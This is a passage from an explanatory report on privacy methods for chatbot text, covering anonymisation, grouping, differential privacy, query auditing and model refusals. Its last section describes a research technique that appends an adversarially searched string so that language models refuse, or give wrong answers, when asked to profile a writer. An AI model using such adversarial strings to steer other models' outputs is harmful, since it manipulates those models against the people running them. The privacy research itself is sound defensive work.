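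The researchers measured usefulness by pairing facts about each interviewee with facts about what that person said, then checking how many of the 4,758 pairs a model could still recover. They used pairs because someone studying the interviews may want to know which kinds of people hold which views. The middle columns of the table show how many of the 53 people each attacking model identified.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Pairings kept |
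|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Infer-and-rewrite loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the loop's eight attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA with a tailored list | **4** | **6** | **0** | 72.0% |

The longer list accounts for most of the gain in privacy. When AURA and the loop both used GPT-4.1 and the same eight attributes, they let through about the same number of identifications. AURA kept 6.4 points more of the pairings because it left the text outside the blanks alone, although the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from almost zero to nearly 13 points. Adding the tailored list cut the identifications for GPT-5.4-mini by more than half, from 14 to 6, with almost no further loss of usefulness.

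Most of what AURA removed was about the speaker. With the eight attributes, a model could still recover 95 per cent of the facts about what people said, but only 75 per cent of the facts about who they were. This suits researchers who study how people use AI, but is less helpful for comparing professions.

The table is more useful for comparing the methods with each other than for measuring how much they improve on unedited text. The researchers chose these 53 people because an attack had already identified them, but a different model might not identify all of them from the original transcripts. GPT-5.4-mini identified 40 people after Presidio had edited the transcripts, and 6 with AURA and the tailored list. It would probably have identified at least 40 from the originals.

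### What a failed guess proves

An office that hides the right cells can prove that no one using the table alone can narrow the count further than 0 to 8. An editor who runs the loop knows only that one model failed to infer the attributes on one list, and another model may give a different result. From the same transcripts edited by Presidio, GPT-5.1 identified 26 people and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40. The three attacking models were also less capable than the best models of late 2026.

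The principle of secondary suppression therefore carries over to text, but without its guarantee. Like statistical offices, editors of text have to check whether what they leave in reveals what they took out. Editors can't calculate the answer, so they have to keep testing with the strongest intruder they can find. Pilán and colleagues, Staab and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all acknowledge that their methods offer no guarantee against a more capable intruder.

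This matters most for published text. An intruder can keep a copy of a transcript and try again whenever a better model appears, and the editor can't remove anything more from that copy.

### Editing one's own messages

Most chatbot users have to decide for themselves what to leave out of their messages. They need to notice what a message reveals and then remove enough of it. Wang, Feamster and colleagues tested both skills. Each of their 240 participants read four short texts and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes. On average, they recognised 48 per cent of the attributes that the texts revealed, compared with 40 per cent for random answers. They recognised a revealed location or relationship status more than 60 per cent of the time, but an occupation only 21 per cent.

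The researchers then told the participants which attribute each text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text. They gave ChatGPT the same information and a similar instruction. They also tested Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in a message and either replaces them with placeholders or makes them vaguer.

| Who or what rewrote the text | Rewrites that prevented the inference |
|---|---|
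| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | **50%** |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using vaguer wording | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78 per cent of texts in which it found something to change, and its designers didn't build it to prevent inference. ChatGPT failed in half the cases, which fits the evidence for the loop, since it had one attempt and no feedback on whether it had succeeded.

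Participants often changed the wrong words. One text began "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!" A participant who deleted "career-wise" left "MBA" in the text, while another succeeded by changing "MBA" to "my degree". In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common approach but worked only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for generalising and 63 per cent for deleting. The researchers chose the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates show which approaches work better but not how often they would succeed in general.

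The 28 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how well people protect themselves, because real users aren't told which attribute their message reveals. But the texts were invented comments about other people's lives, and users may take more care with their own secrets.

### Editing a request before the chatbot sees it

Software could do this work for users by editing each request before it leaves their computer or their employer's network. Grötzner and Tippe designed a gateway that does this, based on the motivated intruder test. Its language model follows written rules based on European data protection law and German law on trade secrets. It first deletes sensitive details that the request doesn't need. It then replaces names and confidential project titles with invented ones and generalises other identifying details. If it estimates that the edited description still fits fewer than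 five people, it deletes more.

In one request, a student mentioned a degree from TU Berlin, a final grade of 1.2 and a particular scholarship. The gateway changed the first two to "a German technical university" and "a very good final grade", which is enough detail for career advice.

On 127 test requests, the gateway removed every direct identifier of a person, while Presidio removed 53 per cent. The gateway also removed 90 per cent of the trade secrets that a reader could work out only from context, while Presidio removed 3 per cent. The gateway did worst on long requests for career advice. In one, the user wanted advice about a niche topic and a specific published paper, and the gateway left both in because the question made no sense without them. In another, a doctoral student in Germany described work on industrial cybersecurity. The human reviewers couldn't agree whether one person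 or more than five fitted that description, and the gateway's threshold of five depends on the same kind of guess.

Reviewers also compared the chatbot's answers to the original requests with its answers to the edited ones. The table shows how often editing made an answer generic, wrong or useless.

| Type of request | Number | Gateway | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions and tasks | 75 | 16% | 17% |
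| Invented requests full of personal and business details | 25 | 28% | 16% |
| Long, detailed personal stories | 27 | 15% | 41% |

The gateway preserved the meaning of stories much better than Presidio did, but it did more damage to the requests full of identifiers. In one of these, a user couldn't activate a photo editor and gave its name, a licence key and an error code. The gateway deleted the key and replaced the product's name with an invented one. The error code no longer matched the named product, so the chatbot could offer only general advice.

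Grötzner and Tippe conclude that strong privacy and high usefulness can be mutually exclusive in technical subjects. The photo editor is a weak example, because its name hardly identifies anyone. The gateway hid the name as confidential business information, but a better rule would have kept it and removed only the licence key. The niche topic and the published paper are stronger examples, because the details needed for a good answer also point to the writer. The damage to one in six everyday requests is harder to justify, because the researchers had already screened these requests to exclude real people's identifiers.

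A gateway also has to run somewhere the chatbot's provider can't see. Grötzner and Tippe used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs on Google's servers, to simulate a private model, because the small models they tried on an ordinary graphics card couldn't detect sensitive information reliably. Edits took about 14 seconds on average. Li and colleagues' results suggest this is becoming less of an obstacle, since AURA worked about as well with a downloadable model of 27 billion parameters as with GPT-4.1. In that test, though, a different model with web access created the tailored list, so a fully private version would need another way to create it.

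### When the question is the secret

All these methods work best on details that the user didn't need to mention. Suppose a user asks, "I take metformin and I've been vomiting since last night. Should I take tonight's dose?" The answer depends on the drug, so the chatbot can't give specific advice if an editor changes "metformin" to "a medicine". But if the editor keeps the drug's name, anyone who reads the message can infer that the user probably has diabetes.

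A statistical office can leave a sensitive count out of a table without the patients directly losing anything, but the user with the sick stomach has to mention the drug to get the answer. Grötzner and Tippe accept this, and their gateway deliberately lets a medical condition through as long as nobody can tell whose it is. In disclosure control terms, it limits identity disclosure and allows attribute disclosure.

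If the user leaves out her town, her job and her children's ages, a stranger who steals the logs will find it harder to work out who she is. But the provider may already have her name from her account, and it learns about the metformin because she asked about it.

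## Grouping people together and adding noise

An editor who removes clues from a message can't say how well the edits would protect against a more skilled intruder. Grouping people together and adding noise are two families of methods that come with a stated limit on the risk of disclosure. Grouping makes each person in a release look the same as several others. Adding noise makes the released data partly random, so an intruder can't be sure what the true data were.

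### Groups of matching records

The invented file meets the rule of k-anonymity, with k = 2, once the office deletes the names and the row for Omar, the only vet:

| Age | Job | Town | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Teacher | Milford | Diabetes |
| 34 | Teacher | Milford | Diabetes |
| 41 | Driver | Eastham | Asthma |
| 41 | Driver | Eastham | None |

Both teachers have diabetes, so an intruder still learns Anna's diagnosis. The rule limits identity disclosure but not attribute disclosure, and a larger k doesn't help if everyone in the group has the same illness.

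Two proposed repairs add a condition on the confidential column. Under l-diversity, every group must contain at least l different confidential values. Under t-closeness, the mix of confidential values in every group must be within a distance t of the mix in the whole file. The table gives a small example of each, for a larger file in which 10 per cent of people have diabetes.

| Rule | What it requires of each group | A group that passes but still reveals something |
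|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity, k = 2 | At least two people | Two teachers who both have diabetes |
| l-diversity, l = 2 | At least two different diagnoses | Two teachers, one with type 1 diabetes and one with type 2 |
| t-closeness, t = 0.1 | Between 0 and 20 per cent with diabetes | Ten teachers, two of whom have diabetes |

The last group doubles the intruder's estimate, from 10 to 20 per cent. An office can prevent this increase by setting t to zero, so that every group has the same mix of illnesses as the whole file. In the small file, this means merging the teachers and drivers into one group of four. Nobody can then use the file to learn whether teachers have more diabetes than drivers, which may be why a researcher wanted the file.

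### Why one conversation has no group

These rules only work on a set of records that an office releases together. A user who asks whether to take metformin while vomiting sends one message and needs one answer. To put her in a group of five, software would have to generalise her message until it matched four others, perhaps to "Should someone who is ill take a medicine?" It would have to generalise a long history even more.

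A group might not help her even if she had one. If 1,000 other people asked the same question, most of them would have diabetes too, so the group would have the same flaw as the two teachers. And if the intruder is the provider, or someone with access to her account, they know which message is hers.

A provider can publish statistics about many conversations without publishing anything a user wrote. For example, it can report that 1,000 users asked about diabetes drugs in March.

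### Usage statistics with a minimum group size

Anthropic produces such statistics with a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Counting accounts matters because one person can write many conversations.
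4. A second model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. A model checks these descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the steps on 5,000 conversations, using a model to rate how identifiable someone was from each text, which corresponds to identity disclosure. About 10 per cent of the original conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, the rating model was right 98 per cent of the time.

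*Urania*, a paper from Google (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), describes Clio's protection as loosely based on k-anonymity. Records in a k-anonymous group have identical quasi-identifiers, whereas conversations in a Clio group only have similar topics, and a model writes the group's description. A minimum of 100 accounts doesn't stop the model from mentioning a detail that came from one of them. Preventing that depends on the model following its instructions and on the final check. Tamkin and colleagues accept that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to such rich descriptions.

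In 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research teams use it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that each team studied about 250,000 conversations and saw only the descriptions and percentages. According to its appendix (Anthropic, 2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. Anthropic modelled the intruder on the regulator's motivated intruder test, except that it assumed the intruder had access to the most capable AI models. The researchers identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

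The appendix also describes the problem that secondary suppression solves in official tables. Suppose the results for a group of 100 conversations list 70 per cent with low frustration and 29 per cent with medium. The system hides the last category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it leads to a disclosure about someone identifiable. It applies similar reasoning to group size. Narrowing a topic to 20 real people is worse if they want to end a relationship than if they like swimming, and a fixed k does not account for that difference.

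Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that a minimum group size can fail against a determined intruder. They recovered the illnesses of about 2 per cent of invented patients from a local copy of Clio with 100,000 chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its real system.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy replaces the assumption that a group hides its members with a limit on what any one record can change. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) give the standard formula in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*. In slightly different notation:

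P(*M*(*D*₁) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*₂) is in *S*)

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are any two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is a computation that includes random noise, *S* is any set of possible results, and e is about 2.72. The number ε (epsilon), known as the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is small, every result is almost as likely without a given record as with it, which turns the with-and-without standard into a guarantee. Some versions add a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare exceptions.

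Suppose an intruder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone's conversation is in a dataset. Bayes' rule gives the most that the published result can change this belief:

| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Belief rises from 10% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

A claim that a system is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε. Where the noise is added also matters, because the same formula protects different things depending on where it is applied.

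| Where the noise goes | What it limits | What it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|
| A model's training | What the model reveals about one text it learned from | What the model infers from text a user types later |
| Usage statistics | What the published figures reveal about one conversation | What the provider learns from the conversations it holds |
| The user's own message | What anyone who receives the message learns from it | What earlier messages or account details reveal |

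### Noisy statistics about conversations

Urania applies the formula to usage statistics. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several such systems, notes that Urania can be seen as a differentially private version of Clio. Urania groups conversations with a method that includes noise, adds noise to the size of each group, and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the keywords with the highest results. A model then writes a description of the group from those keywords alone.

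For the question about metformin, the keywords might be "medication", "diabetes" and "dosage". The model that writes the description never receives a conversation, so it can't repeat a street name from one, even if it follows instructions badly. Each noisy step uses part of the budget, and the total ε is the sum of the parts. A drawback is that a description made from common keywords can't include an unusual detail, even a harmless one that would interest a researcher.

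Google has since used Urania on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*. They sorted requests for images into about 800 groups, with titles such as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing", and found that nearly 80 per cent of the social and viral requests involved people. The total ε was at most 0.04, the first row of the table above. Because of the noise, they could not precisely compare how long or complex the requests were in different categories.

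The guarantee applies per conversation rather than per person. If someone had 100 conversations in the sample, the limits would add up to an ε of 4, which allows an intruder's belief that the person was in the data to rise from 10 to as much as 86 per cent. The real leak could be far smaller, and a random sample would rarely include so many conversations from one user. But a provider that wants to promise protection to people has to set the limit per account.

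### Hiding a fact about the whole dataset

Differential privacy is designed to leave patterns across many people visible, but sometimes the pattern itself is sensitive. A hospital might want to share chats between patients and its support service without revealing what proportion of the patients have diabetes. Adding noise to each chat separately won't hide that proportion, because the random errors largely cancel out over thousands of chats. Deleting the chats about diabetes may not hide it either, since someone could still estimate it from the patients' ages.

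Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) designed *QuanText* for this problem. The data holder lists the attributes that matter, such as illness, age and topic. Software uses a public dataset to estimate how these attributes are related and builds several alternative mixes of them. It picks one at random from the mixes closest to the real one, and a language model rewrites the texts to match it. In one example, a positive tweet about climate change becomes a negative one.

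The guarantee limits how much the release improves an intruder's chance of guessing the secret share. If the limit is a factor of two, for example, a one-in-ten chance before the release becomes at most one in five. The proof assumes ideal conditions, including a known limit on how much a text's style reveals about its content. That limit is hard to measure in practice. In experiments, QuanText balanced protection and usefulness better than the other methods Wang and colleagues tried.

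Changing the apparent share of patients with diabetes from 12 to 15 per cent protects the hospital's secret but does little for individual patients, because the guarantee does not limit what an intruder can learn about any one of them.

### Noise during training

Developers can apply differential privacy while they train a model by limiting how much any one text can change the model and adding noise to each change. This makes it harder to use the finished model to recover something a person wrote, such as a phone number in an old forum post.

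The formula doesn't protect the user who later asks about metformin. The link between metformin and diabetes appears in many texts, so a model can learn it without relying on any one of them. The formula compares two models whose training data differ by one text. It doesn't limit how differently one finished model responds to two different messages. If the user never contributed to the training data, there is no text of hers to remove, and her protection under the formula is perfect. An intruder who gives her message to the model still raises the estimated probability that she has diabetes from 10 to 67 per cent, as in the earlier example.

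Private training would help her if the provider used her conversation to train its next model. But that is a separate risk, and it has received most of the attention. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92 per cent concerned either models repeating their training data or direct leaks of chats. Inference of personal attributes shared the remaining 8 per cent with two other problems.

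### Randomised response

To limit what the provider learns, the noise has to go into the message before the user sends it. The formula then compares messages instead of datasets:

P(the provider receives *z* | the user wrote *x*) ≤ e^ε × P(the provider receives *z* | the user wrote *x*′)

This has to hold for any two messages *x* and *x*′. With a small ε, whatever the provider receives is almost as likely to have come from a request for a crossword clue as from the question about metformin, so the chatbot can't determine which one to answer.

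For a yes-or-no question, the method works well. Survey researchers have used randomised response since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing subjects. Each person secretly tosses a coin. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore give the true answer three times in four. If the question is whether they have diabetes, the likelihood ratio for a "yes" is:

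P("yes" | diabetes) ÷ P("yes" | no diabetes) = 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

This corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If 10 per cent of people have diabetes, a "yes" raises the odds that a person has it from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25 per cent. Anyone who says "yes" can plausibly claim that the coin determined their answer. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate, because the share of "yes" answers should be 25 per cent plus half the true rate. If 30 per cent say "yes", about 10 per cent have diabetes.

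People mention the same fact to a chatbot many times. If software adds fresh noise each time, the likelihood ratios multiply, so ten messages that each allow a ratio of up to 3 together allow a ratio of up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

| Noisy answers about diabetes | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 3 | 25% |
| Seven "yes", three "no" | 81 | 90% |
| Eight "yes", two "no" | 729 | 98.8% |
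| Ten "yes" | 59,049 | 99.98% |

Someone with diabetes would give seven or eight "yes" answers on average, so the middle rows are more typical than the last. Software could avoid this build-up by tossing the coins once and repeating the same answer. With free text, it would first have to recognise every message that relates to diabetes, including one about blood sugar or a foot clinic.

### Noise on words

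Most early attempts to apply differential privacy to text add noise to one word at a time. Software represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. It adds random noise to these numbers and replaces the word with the one whose numbers are now closest. Other versions draw the replacement at random from a list, favouring words close in meaning to the original.

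A user might tell a chatbot, "I take metformin and I've been vomiting since last night." With a little noise, the message might become "I take insulin and I've been coughing since last evening." A reader can still infer diabetes, but the chatbot will give advice about the wrong drug and the wrong symptom. With a lot of noise, it might become "We paint gravel but they had been Tuesday under large soup," which hides both the diabetes and what the user wanted help with.

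Moderate noise doesn't solve the problem, because these methods relax the formula so that the limit depends on how far apart two words are in meaning. The closer the meanings, the harder the words are to tell apart. The closest words to "metformin" are likely to be other diabetes drugs, so these methods hide which drug the user takes better than they hide why she takes it.

The budgets also add up over a text. Meisenbacher and colleagues used reviews averaging about 208 words, so at an ε of 1 per word, an average review has a total ε of about 208. If each word were one unit of distance from its alternative, the formula would allow a likelihood ratio of e²⁰⁸, roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros. That guarantee rules out almost nothing, so any real protection has to come from the practical difficulty of undoing the changes.

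### Tests of noisy text against models

Meisenbacher and colleagues tested how hard it is to undo noise added to text. They took 17,295 reviews by the ten most active reviewers in a set of Yelp business reviews and applied SanText, a method that replaces the words it classifies as most sensitive. One intruder trained a program on the original reviews to recognise who wrote them. A better-informed intruder knew the method and trained the program on noisy reviews. They also gave language models three pairs of noisy and original reviews and asked them to reconstruct the rest.

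The table gives the range over three noise levels, with the same total budget for every review. In the last column, 1 indicates the same meaning as the original.

| Version of the reviews | Author identified, basic intruder | Author identified, informed intruder | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 95% | | 1 |
| After SanText | 43–46% | 83–86% | 0.42–0.50 |
| Reconstructed by GPT-4o mini | 33–35% | 69–72% | 0.62–0.67 |
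| Reconstructed by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54–58% | 79–84% | 0.58–0.63 |

An intruder who always guessed the most active author would be right about 17 per cent of the time. SanText therefore gave little protection against an intruder who knew how it worked, and offices have to assume that intruders will find out.

Reconstructing the text with GPT-4o mini made the writers harder to identify, probably because the model replaced their style with its own. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest using such a reconstruction as extra protection. But both models also brought the text closer to its original meaning, which is good for someone who wants to hide that they wrote a review but bad for someone who wants to hide an illness that the text implies.

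The researchers also checked whether a program could still tell positive reviews from negative ones. It scored 93.2 per cent after SanText, compared with 95.7 per cent on the originals. The score was identical at all three noise levels, which suggests that the program may have called every review positive. Even a real success would be weak evidence that the method works for chatbots, which need fine detail to give advice about, for example, a missed dose. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) observes that many methods protect only the less critical parts of a text or suit tasks that don't need such detail, such as judging whether a review is positive.

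Attributes are a more relevant target than authorship. In RAT-Bench, the word-replacement tool TEM hardly reduced the share of people identifiable from implied details. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) tests whether a program can infer an author's gender from noisy text, again with a basic and an informed intruder. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) checks the protection more directly, by testing whether an intruder using a language model can pick the original of a rewritten text from several candidates by its meaning. This is useful when the formal ε is too large to be informative.

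Some newer methods rewrite a whole text at once. DP-Prompt, for example, has a language model paraphrase the text while choosing words more randomly than usual. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods, including DP-Prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the intruder, trying to infer 15 kinds of personal information about everyone mentioned in 675 legal and online texts. Across the tests, protection against inference fell as low as 33 per cent even when a method had masked more than 90 per cent of the revealing phrases. DP-Prompt is designed mainly to disguise an author's style, and a good paraphrase of the question about metformin would still be about metformin.

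### Swapped and false details

Statistical offices also protect people by publishing some wrong values. If an office swaps the diagnoses of Omar and Jan, an intruder who finds the only vet in Milford sees "asthma" instead of "depression". The swap doesn't change the totals for each illness, but it would distort a comparison of illness by job. It also protects people whose rows the office didn't change, because an intruder can't tell which rows were swapped.

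The equivalent for text is to change the clues so that they point to the wrong answer. For example, a message about Wellington's cable car could become one about Lisbon's trams. Oh and colleagues cite Frikha and colleagues (2024) for work on misleading the intruder instead of removing the clues. The advantage over deletion is that a plausible false detail may end the intruder's search, whereas a gap shows that something is missing.

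Replacing personal details with invented ones may not protect people any better than using vaguer wording that is still true. In Pilán and colleagues' test on court rulings, Presidio's invented details protected people about as well as truthful generalisations did, but left the documents less useful.

The harm from a false detail depends on the request. If a user wants help with an apology to her sister, the software can safely change the sister's name and the city, then restore both in the reply. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give needs the answer for the right country. If the software changes "metformin" to the name of a thyroid drug, the chatbot may give sound advice about the thyroid drug. Restoring "metformin" in the reply then makes the problem worse, because the user receives confident instructions for metformin that were written for the other drug. If the chatbot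 keeps notes, the false drug name could also affect its advice months later.

The changes have to be random to protect against an intruder who knows the method. If software always reverses the user's stated sex, the intruder only has to reverse it back. If the software reverses it at random half the time, the intruder learns nothing from it, but the chatbot can't rely on it either.

False details can also harm the user when an intruder believes them. With randomised response, everyone knows that a "yes" may come from the coin, so nobody should treat it as a confession. A disguised message, by contrast, works only if the intruder believes it. An insurer that obtains the message about the thyroid drug may conclude that the user has thyroid disease, and she would have to reveal her real prescription to prove otherwise.

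## Refusing questions about people

Noise and false details protect people by making data less accurate. An organisation can instead keep its data exact and refuse to answer some questions. Statisticians call this query restriction, and developed it for databases that let users choose which counts and totals to request. Some AI models do something similar when they decline to guess a stranger's age or religion.

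### Why a minimum group size fails

The usual rule is to refuse any question whose answer rests on too few people. In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed how to get round it, using an invented database of 12 university employees. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, so the total salary of that group is her salary. Suppose the system refuses questions about fewer than two people. An intruder who knows Dodd's sex and job can ask about two larger groups instead:

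| Total salary of | People | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Female computer science professors | 1 | Refused |
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |

The difference between the two permitted answers is $15,000, which is Dodd's salary. The system also has to refuse questions that cover nearly all the employees, because otherwise the intruder could subtract the total for the other 11 from the total for all 12.

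Denning and colleagues call the group in the last row a tracker. A tracker works only if the intruder knows enough to single out the target. Two women work in the computer science department, so an intruder who knew just Dodd's sex and department would learn only their combined salary.

A general tracker is a single group that an intruder can use against anyone in the database. If the smallest permitted group has *k* people and the database has *n*, any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people will do. Here that means four to eight people, so the seven men qualify. The intruder asks for two totals:

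- men, plus any female computer science professors: $119,000
- women, plus any female computer science professors: $90,000

Every employee except Dodd is in exactly one of these groups, and Dodd is in both. The men's and women's salaries total $194,000, and $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 is again $15,000.

Denning and colleagues found that almost every database has a general tracker and that finding one is usually easy. Raising the minimum group size is a poor remedy, because it blocks honest users before it stops intruders. Adam and Wortmann report in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* that trackers can work even when the minimum is close to half the database, and that no system can set it higher without refusing every question.

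### Checking each question against earlier ones

The two permitted questions about Dodd's colleagues had four women in common. A system could limit how many people any two of a user's questions have in common. If the minimum group has *K* people and the limit is *r*, an intruder needs at least 1 + (*K* − 1) ÷ *r* questions. With a minimum of 100 and a limit of 10, that is only 11 questions. The limit also stops honest users from comparing a group with part of itself, such as all patients with the patients who had a particular treatment.

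Auditing is more precise. The system logs every question a user has asked and refuses the next one only if its answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal someone's value. It answers all other questions exactly. Each total is an equation with one unknown for each person in the group. After answering the question about all women, the system would refuse the next one, because subtracting one total from the other would leave Dodd's salary as the only unknown.

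Auditing takes a lot of computing time. Adam and Wortmann describe an efficient method for auditing totals, but its running time for each new question grows with the square of the number of records, so a database ten times larger takes up to a hundred times as long. They consider the method suitable only for small databases. It also prevents only exact disclosure, so an intruder may still be able to narrow a salary down to a small range.

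Auditing also fails if users work together. One person can ask for the total for all women, and another can ask for the total for all women except computer science professors. Neither person's log shows a problem, but together they can subtract one answer from the other. The system could treat all its users as one person, but then an early user's questions might prevent everyone else from asking theirs.

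### When a refusal gives the answer away

An audit that looks at the true data before deciding whether to answer a query can disclose those data by refusing. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, adapted here to sick leave. A user asks how many days three employees took in total and learns that it was 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three figures, and the system refuses.

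The average is five days, so the largest figure must be at least five. If it were seven, the user wouldn't know whose it was, and the system could safely answer. The answer would reveal individual figures only if the largest were exactly five, because then all three people must have taken five days. So when the system refuses to answer, the user can infer the individual figures that the refusal was meant to protect.

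A refusal can also reveal more when combined with a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the system must not let anyone learn a value to within one point. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values, so the user can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then reports that the second and third values add up to 50. The second can't be close to 100, so the first two must be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

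*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addressed this by making the decision to refuse depend only on what the user already knows, which is the questions so far and the answers to the earlier ones. Once the system has given the total of 15, it refuses to give the largest figure whatever the true figures are, because some sets of figures with that total would make the answer revealing. The user could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. The drawback is that the system refuses even when the figures are 2, 4 and 9, and the answer would not have revealed whose figure was whose.

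An office can avoid refusals altogether by adding some noise to every answer. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer note that this was the original purpose of differential privacy.

### What models refuse to infer

A minimum group size does not work for a chatbot, because most questions about a conversation concern one person. The chatbot has to answer or refuse based on the request itself, but the same request can be harmless or harmful. A novelist might ask what a letter suggests about an invented character, and a stalker might ask the same question about a real person.

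The evidence on when models refuse these questions is patchy. Krčo and colleagues tried newer GPT models as the intruder in RAT-Bench but found that GPT-5 often refused to guess a person's attributes, so they used GPT-4.1. In other studies described earlier, GPT-5.4 inferred attributes from simulated conversations about mental health, and GPT-5.1 identified people from edited interviews. Yan and colleagues say that requests to infer attributes look harmless and do not trigger refusals, but they tested only models older than GPT-5.

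Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to infer people's age, gender, religion and other attributes from 8,011 real conversations. It answered for 7,481 conversations, or 93 per cent. Models are generally less likely to refuse a request that does not reveal its purpose.

Refusals can also depend on which group a request mentions. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested requests to alter people's photographs to fit a named identity and reports that GPT refused much more often than Gemini. It also reports more refusals for requests with the word "gay" than for those with "straight", and more for requests that named Asian or Hispanic identities than for those that named Black or White ones. Editing a photograph is a different task from profiling a writer, but a model that treats some groups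 as more sensitive than others could also protect people unevenly when it reads text.

### Informative refusals by a chatbot

Kimi's refusals show the problem that Kenthapadi and colleagues tried to solve. The researchers used the same prompt for every conversation, so whether the model refused depended on the conversation, and most refusals concerned controversial topics. Someone who saw only the list of refusals could therefore guess which people had discussed something controversial.

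The same flaw would do more harm in an assistant that keeps notes on its user and also deals with other people. Suppose a user's colleague asks the assistant whether the user has any health problems that might affect a trip. Suppose also that the assistant refuses for 90 per cent of users with diabetes, because its notes mention the illness, but for only 5 per cent of users without it. A refusal is 18 times as likely if the user has diabetes, so it reveals as much as the earlier question about metformin did.

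The statisticians' rule also works well here. The assistant should decline every question about its user's health, even when the notes contain nothing about the user's health. The decision to decline would then depend only on the question, so the colleague would learn nothing from a refusal. A healthy user would lose the convenience of having the assistant answer "no" to such questions.

### Who holds the text

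Refusal works better for an assistant like this than in most conversations, because the colleague can reach the notes only through the assistant. The same is true of a statistical database, where the office holds the only copy of the records, so every question has to go through its system.

If one model refuses, the husband with years of messages from his wife can give them to another. Two database users had to cooperate to defeat an audit, but he can evade refusals alone because no provider sees what he asked elsewhere. He can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's controls.

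### Text written to make a model refuse

A user can't choose which model an intruder will use, but can change the text before anyone else gets it. Yan and colleagues designed two ways to change text that people post online. One is a version of the infer-and-rewrite loop that also measures which words the model relies on most. The other keeps the original words and adds a short string at the end that makes a model likely to refuse when someone asks it to infer the writer's attributes.

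Software finds the string by trial and error, replacing parts at random and keeping the versions that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I". It then searches for versions that make the next word "cannot" or "apologize". The search requires the model's probability for each possible next word. Yan and colleagues had these probabilities only for open-weight models, so they could test only rewriting on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

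The table shows the percentage of attributes that each model inferred correctly from synthetic comments. GPT-4o did the rewriting.

| Intruder's model | Original text | Rewritten | With added string | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 21% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 50% | 18% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 19% | 10% | 4% |
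| GPT-4o | 71% | 27% | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 24% | | |

Qwen tended to name the attributes even after it had begun to refuse, so the researchers instead used a string that steered it to a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman.

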